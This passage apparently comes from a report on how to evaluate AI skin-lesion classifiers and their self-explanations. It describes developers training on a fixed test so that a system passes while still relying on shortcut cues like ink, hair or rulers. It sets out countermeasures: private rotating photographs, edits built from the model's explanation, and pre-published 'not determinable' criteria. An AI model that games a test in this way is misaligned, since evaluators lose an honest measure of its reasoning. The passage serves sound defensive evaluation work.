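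Developers must not be able to train on the test. If they have the 100 border pairs, they can train a system to respond to those borders while it still relies on ink, hair or rulers. *CAMEO* (2026) lists hair and rulers among the cues that have let skin classifiers stay accurate even with the lesion cut out of the picture. The grader can keep the photographs private and replace them between rounds. Ding and colleagues add another protection by building each edit from the model's explanation. A model whose explanation mentions colour is tested on colour, so developers have no fixed list of edits to train on.

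The criteria for "not determinable" should be public before any results come in. Otherwise a friendly grader can file awkward failures there, and a hostile one can force a verdict from thin evidence. For this case they might be:

- Calibration: fewer than 110 independent biopsies at the stated confidence.
- Diagnosis: no biopsy, or one that the reviewing doctors can't agree on.
- Match with the system's state: a 95% interval more than 20 points wide.
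- Reason: no edit of any kind changes the answer. *Counterfactual Tests* likewise reports no rate of mention when no answers change.
- Basis: a log that doesn't cover everything the system could have opened.

Under the third criterion, the grader could not have marked the claim "no fault found" based on 17 matching answers out of 20, because the confidence interval for the match rate is 31 percentage points wide. The grader would have to mark the claim "not determinable" or repeat the question about 30 more times.
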